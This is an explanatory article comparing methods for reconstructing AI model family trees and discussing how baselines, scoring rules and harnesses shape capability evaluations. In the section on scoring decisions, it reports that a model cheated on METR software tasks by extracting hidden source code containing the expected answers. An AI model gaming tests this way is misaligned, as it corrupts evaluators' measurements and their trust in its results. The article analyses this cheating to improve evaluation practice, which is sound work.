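which gives 1 for Base-2 and 5 for Chat-2. Only three points are left, and the same kind of calculation connects them at a second junction. Base-2's branch has a length of 0, Chat-2's has a length of 4, and the link between the two junctions has a length of 1.

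Base-1 belongs at the first junction, even though it wasn't in the data. Base-2's branch has length 0, which puts it at the second junction, where we would expect an ancestor. But the tree doesn't show the direction of descent, and it would look the same if a developer had made Base-2 from Chat-2. The link between the junctions also doesn't show that the second generation inherited weights from the first, because neighbour joining connects all the models in the table, related or not.

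### PhyloLM's trees

Yax and colleagues tested PhyloLM on a family of models whose creators had published its history. The family consisted of Mistral 7B, three models fine-tuned from it, and five that other developers had made from those three. They gave PhyloLM only the last five. With the mathematical contexts, it recovered the correct tree, including the branching points where the four missing ancestors belonged. With the code contexts, the tree's shape was correct, but its root was in the wrong place.

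This is a small test, since five models can form only 15 different unrooted trees in which every junction splits two ways. The error with the code contexts matters more for questions of descent. Neighbour joining produces an unrooted tree, so the software has to choose a root for the drawing. A wrong root reverses the direction of every link between it and the true root. Yax and colleagues therefore drew their larger trees unrooted.

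Many of the 111 open and 45 closed models in those trees are ancestors of others in the collection, whereas biologists can usually assume that the common ancestor is extinct and absent from their data. Mistral 7B, for example, is the ancestor of several models, yet the tree places it at the tip of a branch, like its descendants. In the worked example, Base-2's zero-length branch showed that it belonged at a junction, but real distances contain noise, so an ancestor will usually have a short branch. A sibling that has changed very little will have a short branch too.

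The larger trees mostly grouped the models into their known families. Exceptions included OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which were mixed together despite coming from different organisations. Their developers trained them all on some version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models may therefore share a branch because of similar training data rather than inherited weights.

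Yax and colleagues also suggest that Google's Gemini looks like a further improvement on its predecessor PaLM because it lies further along the same branch. PaLM did come first, but an unrooted tree is not evidence of that. Yax and colleagues also use the distances to predict benchmark scores, which doesn't require a correct root.

### LLM DNA and the midpoint assumption

PhyloLM compares only the first few characters of each continuation, whereas Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare the meaning of whole answers. They gave each of 305 open models 600 prompts, 100 from each of six question and language-understanding datasets. A separate embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers with similar meanings. They joined each model's 600 lists end to end and shortened the result by multiplying it by a table of random numbers, the same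 table for every model. The shortened list is the model's "DNA", and the distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their lists.

Random shortening works because it roughly preserves distances. Wu and colleagues require that, for any two models f and g,

c₁ × d(f, g) ≤ distance between their DNAs ≤ c₂ × d(f, g)

where d is the difference in the models' behaviour and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive numbers. They prove that such a representation exists for any finite set of models, and that the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The proof concerns behaviour on all possible inputs up to a fixed length, which the 600 prompts can only sample.

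To test whether DNA distances reflect kinship, a classifier was trained on them to separate 83 related pairs of models, taken from Hugging Face's records, from 83 random pairs. It was correct for 91.9% of the test pairs, while a similar classifier using PhyloLM's distances was correct for 74.2%. Each test set contained only about 33 pairs, and the classifier doesn't identify which model in a related pair is the parent.

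Wu and colleagues then built a tree by neighbour joining, and it broadly matches the known history. Older models with separate components for reading and writing text come before the now common single-component models, models from 2023 come before those from 2025, and Llama 2 comes before Llama 3. This order is correct only because the root was suitably placed. The software used midpoint rooting, which places the root halfway along the longest path between any two models.

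In the worked example, the longest path runs from Code-1 to Chat-2 and has a length of 9. Its midpoint is 4.5 from Code-1, on the link between the two generations, which is a reasonable place for a root. If the programming training had changed Code-1 twice as much, its branch would have a length of 8 and the longest path would be 13. The midpoint, 6.5 from Code-1, would then lie on Code-1's branch. The rooted tree would show Code-1 splitting off first and Chat-1 as more closely related to Chat-2 than to Code-1, its true sibling.

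Midpoint rooting assumes that the models at the two ends of the longest path have changed equally since their common ancestor. But Wu and colleagues themselves conclude from branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma models evolve faster than Llama models. When they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, 10 examples moved its DNA by 0.69 and 10,000 moved it by only 0.80. A thousand times as much data increased the distance by about 16%, so branch length is a poor measure of how much training separates two models.

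### Ordering parent and child by their weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, look for the direction of descent in the models' weights. Their method, MoTHer, first measures the distance between the weights of every pair of models. In a tree of 21 models, this distance corresponded almost perfectly to the number of fine-tuning steps between two models. Because the distance is symmetric, they needed another property to tell parent from child.

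They chose kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For the weights w in one layer, with average μ, it is

k = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

and MoTHer adds up the values for several layers. Suppose a parent has eight weights: −3, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 and 3. Their kurtosis is 21/3², or 2.33. If fine-tuning moves the two extreme weights to −2 and 2, the kurtosis falls to 1.55.

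Horwitz and colleagues found that the kurtosis of a model's weights rises almost steadily during general training and falls almost steadily during specialised fine-tuning. Their intuition, which they do not prove, is that a model needs more varied weights to handle broad data than a narrow task. The pattern did not hold in training runs that used too high a learning rate and failed to produce a working model. They also tried variance, skewness and entropy, but none changed consistently in one direction.

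To find the tree, MoTHer scores every possible arrow from one model to another. The score is the distance between the two models' weights, plus a penalty if the arrow's direction conflicts with the order of their kurtosis. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the lowest-scoring set of arrows that gives every model except the root exactly one parent and contains no loops.

In an example with three models, Base-1 is the parent of Chat-1 and Code-1. The distance is 2 between Base-1 and Chat-1, 4 between Base-1 and Code-1, and 4.5 between the two children. Base-1 has the highest kurtosis, and the penalty is 0.7. The true tree, with arrows from Base-1 to both children, has a total of 2 + 4 = 6. A tree from Chat-1 through Base-1 to Code-1 has a total of 6.7, because its first arrow points towards higher kurtosis and adds the penalty. Since the penalty is limited, the algorithm can still choose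 a tree that contradicts a misleading kurtosis if the distances strongly favour that tree.

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer on more than 500 image-recognition models they had fine-tuned from known parents. In the four main groups of 105 models each, it recovered 83 to 100% of the links, counting a link only if both its position and direction were correct. It did worst on the group that mixed two common methods, full fine-tuning and training small adapters. The paper reports 90% for that group in its text but 83% in its table. On a deeper tree of 121 models over five generations, it recovered 79% of the links.

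They also tried it on five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion whose history was documented. It recovered every link but one, wrongly making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling. It got the direction right only because the researchers had specified that each version continued the general training of an earlier one, so kurtosis should rise from parent to child. MoTHer always needs this information, which may be hard to supply for a language model such as Llemma. Llemma had hundreds of billions of tokens of further training after Llama 2, and wrongly classing that training as general or specialised would favour the wrong direction.

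### Checking a claimed parent against the training path

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, address a narrower problem. Someone claims that model C was fine-tuned from model P, and an authority with access to both sets of weights has to check the claim. The method doesn't produce a tree. It combines the weights into a third, artificial model:

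θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the claimed parent and child, and θ₀ are the weights the parent's training started from. The artificial model is meant to represent what changed between parent and child. If a weight was 10 at the start, 12 in the parent and 13 in the child, it is 9 in the artificial model. Swapping parent and child would make it 11, so the calculation depends on the claimed direction.

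The idea is that the parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what fine-tuning changed. For language models, Shang and colleagues gave 300 prompts to the parent, the child and the artificial model, collected five answers to each prompt, and turned the answers into lists of numbers. Using pairs of models whose relationship was known, they trained small networks to combine the child's lists with the artificial model's. The score measures how closely the combination matches the parent's lists.

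In three families of image classifiers, true parents scored around 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents around 0.54 to 0.57, and great-grandparents around 0.39 to 0.45. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. An evaluator could therefore use the score to reject a grandparent presented as a parent, which most similarity tests can't do. For language models, the method detected 97% of related pairs in a Llama family with 2% false alarms, and 99% in a Qwen family with 1%.

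Shang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why only a true descendant should pass. Its proof assumes that the difference between two unrelated models can't resemble a fine-tuning step, so the measured error rates are better evidence than the theorem. Distillation weakens the method considerably. When they distilled a descendant into a smaller image classifier with a different architecture, the detection rate fell from 99% to 76%, and it fell as low as 36% for less accurate distilled models. Removing a large share of the weights also makes descent harder to detect, especially in language models, but it damages the model too.

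Outsiders rarely have the parent's starting weights. Shang and colleagues didn't have them for Llama 3.1 8B, so they used the model itself as the starting point and treated models fine-tuned from it as the parents. To test whether Llama 3.1 8B is the parent of another model, an evaluator would need its starting weights, which Meta hasn't published.

### TRACE-Edge and inherited training gains

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* presents TRACE-Edge, a method that finds the direction of descent without access to weights. The tester gives a model a question and its correct answer, and the model returns the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives a log-likelihood that measures how well the model predicts the answer. Fine-tuning on a set of examples raises the log-likelihood on those examples, and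 a child model starts with its parent's gains.

For a possible parent f and child m, the tester calculates the average change in log-likelihood from f to m on each task. If f is the true parent, m should have gained on only one task, the one used for its own fine-tuning, and should have changed little on the others. The score rewards this pattern:

score(f → m) = largest change − max(second-largest change, size of the most negative change)

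Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. Another developer fine-tunes the same base model on summaries. Mathematics training adds 0.5 to the log-likelihood on its task, translation training adds 0.3 and summary training adds 0.4. The table shows the scores of three candidates for the translation model's parent.

| Candidate | Change in mathematics | Change in translation | Change in summaries | Score |
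|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model (true parent) | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Base model (grandparent) | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Summary model (other branch) | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

If the tester reverses the true relationship and treats the translation model as the parent of the mathematics model, the score is −0.3, because the supposed child lacks a gain that its supposed parent has. TRACE-Edge calculates the score for every ordered pair and uses the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm to find the tree with the highest total score.

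The score can fail when the gains are very unequal. If mathematics training had added 0.9 instead of 0.5, the grandparent would score 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the true parent would still score 0.3, so TRACE-Edge would mistake the grandparent for the parent. This is a realistic risk because the researchers observed much larger gains on their mathematics task than on the others.

They built 25 trees from three base models and seven tasks, using five designs with five random seeds each. Every tree had seven or nine models. The next table gives the share of models for which each method found the right parent when given the root. The tester used either the models' fine-tuning examples or new examples of the same kind.

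| Method | With the fine-tuning examples | With new examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Treating every model as a child of the base | 31.7% | 31.7% |

TRACE-Set, a simpler method from the same team, lists the tasks on which each model has clearly improved since the base, then looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. It did better than TRACE-Edge with the fine-tuning examples, but it needs a threshold for "clearly improved", which the researchers chose using other trees. The similarity method finds the shortest undirected tree. Once the root is known, the direction of every link is too, because links must point away from the root.

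With new examples, TRACE-Edge's lead over output similarity is small compared with the variation between trees. The method's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. For trees built from the 8-billion-weight Llama model, it found 23.3% of the parents, while treating every model as a child of the base found 33.3%.

The researchers traced the decline to the inherited gains. They correctly detected 91.7% of the tasks on which a model's ancestors had trained when they used the fine-tuning examples, but only 45.8% when they used new ones. The method therefore depends largely on how well a model remembers particular examples, not on whether it has inherited a skill. A developer auditing a contractor's work may have the fine-tuning examples, but an outsider usually won't.

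TRACE-Edge also assumes the tester knows the root and all the fine-tuning tasks, and that no intermediate model is missing. If the root is unknown, the researchers suggest choosing the model whose log-likelihood varies least between tasks, because repeated fine-tuning should make a model's performance more uneven. This method picked the right root in 22 of 25 trees with the fine-tuning examples and in 15 of 25 with new examples. With the root chosen this way, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 71.0% and 47.5%, respectively.

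### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Output | Tested on | Accuracy | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyloLM | Generated text | Unrooted tree | 156 models, with a known tree for 5 | Correct shape for the 5 | Wrong root with code contexts; ancestors drawn as leaves |
| LLM DNA | Generated text | Distances and a midpoint-rooted tree | 305 models | 91.9% of pairs correctly sorted into related and unrelated | Root depends on equal rates of change |
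| MoTHer | All weights and the type of training | Directed tree | Over 500 image models | 83 to 100% of links in the main groups | Wrong direction if the type of training is wrong |
| Trajectory attestation | Weights of both models and the parent's starting weights | Score for one claimed pair | Image models and 78 language models | 97 to 99% detected, 1 to 2% false alarms (language models) | Distillation; heavy pruning |
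| TRACE-Edge | Log-likelihoods, root and list of tasks | Directed tree | 25 trees of 7 or 9 models | 74.0% of parents, or 55.8% with new examples | Missing fine-tuning examples; very unequal gains |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on LLM DNA's pairs, but about 17% of the time when picking a model's parent in one of TRACE-Edge's seven-model trees and about 5% in one of MoTHer's 21-model trees.

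An evaluator who has the models' weights and knows which model is the root, or base, may not need a separate test for direction. TRACE-Edge connected its models by the distance between their weights and recovered every undirected link in all the trees. Once the root is known, every link points away from it. Outsiders studying a closed family have a harder task because they may have only generated text and may not know whether the developer has released the root.

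### When a model has several parents

All the tree-building methods in the table give each model one parent, but a merged model has more than one, with effects that differ between methods. In the previous section's worked merge of Chat-1 and Code-1, the merged model's weights are equally far from those of Chat-1, Code-1 and Base-1, at a distance of √5, or about 2.24. A method that places links by weight distance therefore cannot distinguish either true parent from the grandparent, and whichever of the three it links to, the tree omits at least one real parent.

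TRACE-Edge would probably give both true parents of the same merge low scores, because it treats a gain combined with a loss as a sign that two models lie on separate branches. Compared with Chat-1, for example, the merged model has probably gained in programming and lost some of its fit to the conversation examples.

Distillation can distort a tree based on outputs in a similar way. Suppose Chat-2 learned so much from Chat-1's answers that the distance between them in the worked table fell from 6 to 3, while the other distances stayed the same. The lowest Q would then be −20, both for Chat-1 with Chat-2 and for Code-1 with Base-2. Neighbour joining would correctly bring teacher and student together, but it would also pair Code-1 with Base-2, even though their distance hasn't changed and they have no special connection.

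In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues identified both parents of every merged model they tested. They merged three unrelated image models in pairs, fine-tuned several copies of each merge and each original, and compared the results with the average weights of each original's descendants. Unrelated parents are an easy case because their weights differ so much. Most merges combine models that share a base, and for these an evaluator would first have to subtract the base's weights, as modelDNA does.

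Evaluators can also check whether any tree fits the distances. Four models can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each division gives a sum, the distance within one pair plus the distance within the other. If a tree fits exactly, the two largest sums are equal. In the original table the sums are 9, 11 and 11. After the distillation they are 8, 9 and 11, so no tree fits exactly. Noise also causes small mismatches, but a large mismatch that persists with new prompts is a reason to look for a second parent or a teacher.

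## The baselines that make an intermediate capability visible

An evaluator can't infer what an earlier model could do just from knowing that a later model descends from it. Many tests give credit only for a finished task, so a precursor that had part of a capability may have scored zero. To detect that partial capability, the evaluator needs a finer score and a baseline to compare it with.

### Why a half-formed capability can look like none

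Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to get through all of them in a row. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰. The number of attempts a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p¹⁰)

| Success per step | Finishes the task | Average steps before the first failure | Attempts needed |
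|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.0 | about 3,070 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 3.6 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.6 | 4 |

If a tester ran the weakest of these models 100 times, there is about a 91% chance that all the runs would fail. The tester then couldn't distinguish it from a model that can't do any of the steps. Between the first and second rows, the success rate per step rises by 60%, but the completion rate rises about 110-fold.

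Real steps aren't independent, and a model may notice an error and try again. Suppose the harness allows one retry per step. The weakest model then completes each step with probability 0.75 and finishes 5.6% of its attempts. Someone who compared this with the earlier 0.1% would see a large gain, although the model hadn't changed.

Guarding against lucky results by requiring more than one success can also hide a weak capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. A model that finishes the ten-step task 11% of the time would meet this standard only about 9% of the time.

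### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On this view, a precursor's near-zero score is weak evidence that its successor will also lack the ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the researchers' choice of score. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then approximately

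share of answers exactly right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

If a model gets each token right with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 increases the share of five-token answers that are entirely correct from 3% to 33% and then 77%. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 and then 0.25. With much longer answers, the share that are entirely correct stays near zero until p is close to 1, but the average number of wrong tokens still falls in proportion to 1 − p.

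Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same answers by how many changes would make them correct, they found steady improvement with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. A test with 100 problems can't register a success rate of 0.1%, so small tests had made weak models look as if they couldn't do the arithmetic at all.

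They found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under just two scores. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point if the model rated the correct option of a multiple-choice question as most likely. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 49%, and its successor gives it 51%. The point score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers switched to the Brier score for Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by applying a cut-off to an error that fell smoothly. They did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

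Later work found jumps that remained when the score was changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only when the models' pre-training loss, their average error in predicting text, fell below a certain point. This doesn't directly contradict the LaMDA result, because Schaeffer and colleagues compared models by size and used other tasks. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the finding led to a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if only models with a lower loss have it.

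A precursor's loss has limits as a warning signal. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, mentions two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in their emergent abilities on data that differed from their training data.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time during training. These measures capture basic features of text from small models, so the changes are weak evidence about complex skills in large ones. A broader survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside models during a single training run.

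Evaluators can tell which kind of jump they have by rescoring the results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. It also recommends looking for measures inside the model that change before the visible jump. If the jump remains after these checks, the claim of emergence is stronger, and a smooth trend across earlier releases may not warn of the next jump.

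If a harm requires a model to complete an entire task, the all-or-nothing completion rate is the better measure of what the model can do today. A partial score is better for showing how much of the task the model still can't do.

### Partial progress on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) scores partial progress in a test called The Last Ones. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

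If AISI had recorded only completions, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. The step score shows that an earlier model could already get halfway. It doesn't show whether Mythos Preview inherited anything from Opus 4.6, but the comparison of scores doesn't depend on that.

A version of the ten-step calculation can test whether the steps are about equally hard. If they were, and a single failure ended an attempt, a model that averaged 16 of 32 steps would have about a 0.953 probability of succeeding at each step and would finish about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 should then have finished about two of its 10 attempts, but it finished none. The chance of that would be about 9%, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the later steps are harder. A model that completes half the steps may therefore have overcome less than half the difficulty. An average of 16 could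 describe a model that always stops at step 16 or one whose results vary widely, so evaluators should also publish the results of individual attempts.

Step scores can also show where a model failed. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, which was designed to test attacks on industrial systems. But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office technology, so AISI pointed out that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at the industrial part.

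AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If two equally good checkpoints had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would have at least six of them about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower completions make a real improvement more likely. Evaluators who use "Mythos Preview" as a baseline therefore have to state which checkpoint they mean.

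A finer score doesn't help if all the tasks are too easy or too hard. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes two sets of cybersecurity challenges that the models had largely mastered and a third that was still too difficult, so none of them showed much about progress since Gemini 2.0. Google also used a new set of 48 challenges, each aimed at one of four skills. The Gemini 2.5 models did significantly better on these than their predecessors at every level of difficulty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hardest.

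### What each baseline rules out

Even a detailed score needs a comparison. Each of the baselines below tests a different explanation for a model's result.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Chance | The model was guessing |
| Base model before fine-tuning | The ability was already there before fine-tuning |
| Previous release, tested in the same way | The gain came from a change in the test |
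| Unrelated model of similar general ability | Any model this capable would do as well |
| Humans, with time and expertise stated | The score is high only because the task is easy |

For a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can correct for chance with

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the model's score and c is the score expected from guessing. A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly has a corrected score of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly, it would know 20 of 100 answers and guess another 20 of the remaining 80. Partial knowledge complicates this interpretation. A model that could always eliminate two wrong options but then had to guess would have a corrected score of 33% without being sure of any answer.

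Luck can still affect the corrected score. Guessing gives 40% or more about 10% of the time on a test with 20 questions, but hardly ever on one with 100. The chance level also depends on the rules. If the tester accepts either of two independent guesses, it rises from 25% to about 44%, so a score of 40% is no evidence of knowledge. A model may also prefer the first option regardless of its content, so Google shuffled the options over 100 runs when it tested the Gemini models on biology and chemistry. For a task with steps, evaluators can estimate the chance level by running a program that does nothing or picks its actions at random, since even that may complete some early steps.

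Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base shows how much fine-tuning added. In the example family, Base-1 solved 20 programming tasks and Code-1 solved 60, so most of Code-1's score came after general training. This comparison can mislead because a base model may not respond to a request with an answer. Testers often include a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format, but a model may also learn the task from them. Testers should therefore give both models the same examples, then repeat the comparison without any.

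An unrelated model helps show whether an ability is particular to one lineage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. This weakens any explanation of Mythos Preview's success that relies on something only Anthropic's models inherited. The evaluator should choose an unrelated model with similar general ability, measured on tests that leave out the capability in question, because matching on that capability would hide any difference in it. Even then, the two models may share a source of training data.

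A human baseline means little unless the evaluator states who the people were and how long they had. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the non-profit ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which excludes everyone who failed. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimated from the records of the public games that the average tester would score only 48% on the benchmark's scale. A model that scores 60% could therefore be above or below "human level", depending on which humans the evaluator means.

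AISI timed human experts on over a third of the shorter cybersecurity tasks it uses to track progress, and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few measured times for the six longest tasks. Those tasks matter most for distinguishing the strongest models, so errors in the estimates could noticeably change the results.

Google used a starting solution and an expert's solution as fixed points when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on research engineering. On this scale

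normalised score = (y − y_s) / (y_r − y_s)

where y is the model's result, y_s is the result of a poor but working solution given to the model, and y_r is that of a good solution written by the task's author. If these are 30, 10 and 50, the model has a score of 0.5 and has made half of the expert's improvement. In its best runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. In one of the two settings, Google estimated the best result a model could get from 43 runs of 45 minutes each, which is a different contest from one person making one attempt. Google had also set its alert threshold above human performance, because it expected AI systems to do especially well on short tasks that need little background.

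### How the setup can imitate a new generation

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. Astra's best score on ARC Prize's semi-private games was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

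The 37-point difference between the two best scores is large enough to be mistaken for the gain from a new generation of models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a widely repeated comparison, which also appeared in TNW's own coverage, made this mistake. The comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's result came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. The apparent gain was 92 points, but with both models in the same harness it was 55.

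Two months earlier, OpenAI had measured a similar effect on Sol itself. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. By OpenAI's estimate of the human average, Sol went from about a quarter of average human performance to about four-fifths.

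OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but it has a reasonable argument, because it trains and sells its models with these features. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its own company's tools. Evaluators can use either to compare generations, as long as they use the same one for both models.

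Scoring decisions can have an even larger effect. METR, a research non-profit, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

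| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An increase from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. AISI estimates from METR's results that time horizons on software tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, choosing the last row instead of the first changes the estimate by about 19 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

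Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks, which had the most influence on the result. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done if it had tried honestly. Evaluators who compare Sol with an earlier model should therefore apply the same rule to both and search both sets of attempts equally carefully. If they looked for cheating only in the newer model's attempts, the older model would keep points for cheating that the newer one would lose.

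### Why older models have to be run again

An old published score describes the old model in an old harness. To separate a change in the model from a change in the test, the evaluator has to run the old model in the new harness:

total gain = (old model, new harness − old model, old harness) + (new model, new harness − old model, new harness)

If a new model is tested with better tools than the old one had, the gap between their scores combines the effect of the tools with the difference between the models. Retesting the old model with the new tools separates the two. Suppose Chat-1 scored 20% when it came out and Chat-2 now scores 50% with better tools. If Chat-1 scores 40% with the same tools, the tools account for 20 of the 30 points, and only the other 10 reflect a difference between the models. An old score that is too low is especially harmful if a developer uses it to justify lighter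 tests of the next model.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are missing part of this comparison. OpenAI's improved score for Sol came from the public games and Astra's 99.9% came from the semi-private ones, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of improvement. The two sets may differ in difficulty, as Sol's official scores of 13.3% and 7.8% suggest.

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI in the same harness. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each could use far more tokens than such tests usually allow, submit answers repeatedly, and continue from a summary when its history became too long. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers started summarising at 130,000 tokens, well within the smallest context window among the models.

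The larger token allowance had very different effects on different tests. The table gives the six models' average gain beyond the usual allowance, or beyond its upper end if published tests used a range.

| Test | Usual allowance, in tokens | New allowance | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
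| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

An evaluator who adopted the larger allowance without rerunning the older models could wrongly attribute about 12 points of improvement on either of the first two tests to a better model. These figures are averages with a wide spread, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

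The gains also differed between generations, so evaluators can't add a fixed correction to old scores. As the allowance grew on FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving earlier than the later models, which generally kept improving. A small allowance would have hidden part of the newer models' advantage. Dividing the same total allowance among ten separate attempts tended to help older models more than newer ones on all five tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

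On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the harness showed the models whether an answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over a wide range of allowances, giving every generation the same allowances and rules. Their experiment provides direct evidence about rerunning older models, but it used one simple harness, and a specialised one could produce larger or smaller effects.

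When evaluators can't rerun an old model in a new setup, they can test the new model in the old one. AISI does this on its shorter cybersecurity tasks, where it still limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that the limit understates what recent models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it. Evaluators can use a fixed setup to track the trend and a more generous one to get the best estimate of current capability, although running both costs more.

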